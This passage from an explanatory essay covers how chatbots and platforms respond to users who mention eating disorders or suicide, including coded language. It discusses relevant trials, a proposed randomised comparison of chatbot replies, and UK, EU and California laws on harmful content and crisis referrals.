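More than half of the reluctant Koko users said they just wanted to chat, so many of them will probably leave if a chatbot replies only with a phone number. Because users also fear the police, the chatbot should probably explain what a service will do before recommending it. If a coded message led to an unannounced call to parents or the police, word would spread quickly and users would have a strong reason to replace the code. A company might still decide to make that call when someone's life is in immediate danger.

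We know little about which replies improve health. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a support chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. That chatbot follows fixed rules, and its users had already asked for help, unlike many people who mention an eating disorder to a general assistant.

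Two other trials concern help from people, though neither is about eating disorders. *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 1)* (2023) registers a trial on a site for US service members and veterans, where software identifies posts that show distress and researchers encourage other members to reply. Screenwise, a site for parents, describes a planned trial by Morgiève and colleagues (2026) that will compare contact from a professional on social media with a list of resources, for young people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

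A chatbot company could run a similar comparison. When a user mentioned an eating disorder without asking for anything dangerous, the chatbot would give one of three replies at random: a brief refusal with a link, a supportive reply with the same link, or a supportive reply with an offer to connect them to a counsellor. A month later, the company would ask users who had agreed to take part about their symptoms and treatment. It should also check whether they had started to word their messages differently, since a reply that leads people to hide their illness could look successful in the company's records.

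### What the law requires

The UK's rules address coded terms directly. The Online Safety Act 2023 places anything that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or an eating disorder in its top category of content harmful to children. Services on which users share content must have proportionate systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering it, and search services must have systems designed to minimise the risk. A code of practice for search services, covering moderation, reporting and user support, took effect on 25 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services entered into force*.

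*Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), from the regulator Ofcom, says that in unclear cases companies should consider the context of a post, which "could include any code words, substitute terms and phrases, hashtags, emojis", as well as sounds, comments and the group in which someone shared it. A picture that looks harmless can therefore count as harmful because of its hashtag. But companies only have to consider information that is "reasonably available" to them, and it isn't obvious whether that includes the meaning of a word that only a small community understands.

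The Act's use of "promotes" revives a difficulty from 2012, when Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr said they would separate accounts that promote eating disorders from those that offer support. Gerrard argues that this misunderstood communities that do both. Ofcom partly avoids the problem by accepting that a recovery post can be harmful even if the writer means well, for instance when the comments under it describe methods. In slides about the UK rules, Lazarus (2026) similarly gives more weight to how children encounter content than to the poster's intention, and lists removing potentially harmful posts from children's feeds as one measure. A platform could do that to a recovery post without punishing its writer or hiding it from adults. The duties to protect children don't protect adults with eating disorders, but the Act's separate duties on illegal content cover users of every age.

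The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. It has no specific rule about coded terms, but this duty applies however users word their posts. Platforms must also give reasons when they remove or demote a post for breaking their rules, and most must let the user complain. Dani never received an explanation, but someone in her position would now have a right to one.

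Some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a protocol for preventing these chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. New York has a similar law. SB 243 doesn't mention eating disorders, so it would cover a chatbot that coaches users to starve only if a court or regulator treated starvation as self-harm. It also doesn't mention coded language or specify how hard a company must try to understand what a user has expressed.

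From July 2027, companies will also have to tell California how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous year. A company could raise that number by showing a helpline after every ambiguous word, but the Koko trial suggests that many people would ignore it. The number of people who contacted the helpline would be more informative, though harder to collect.
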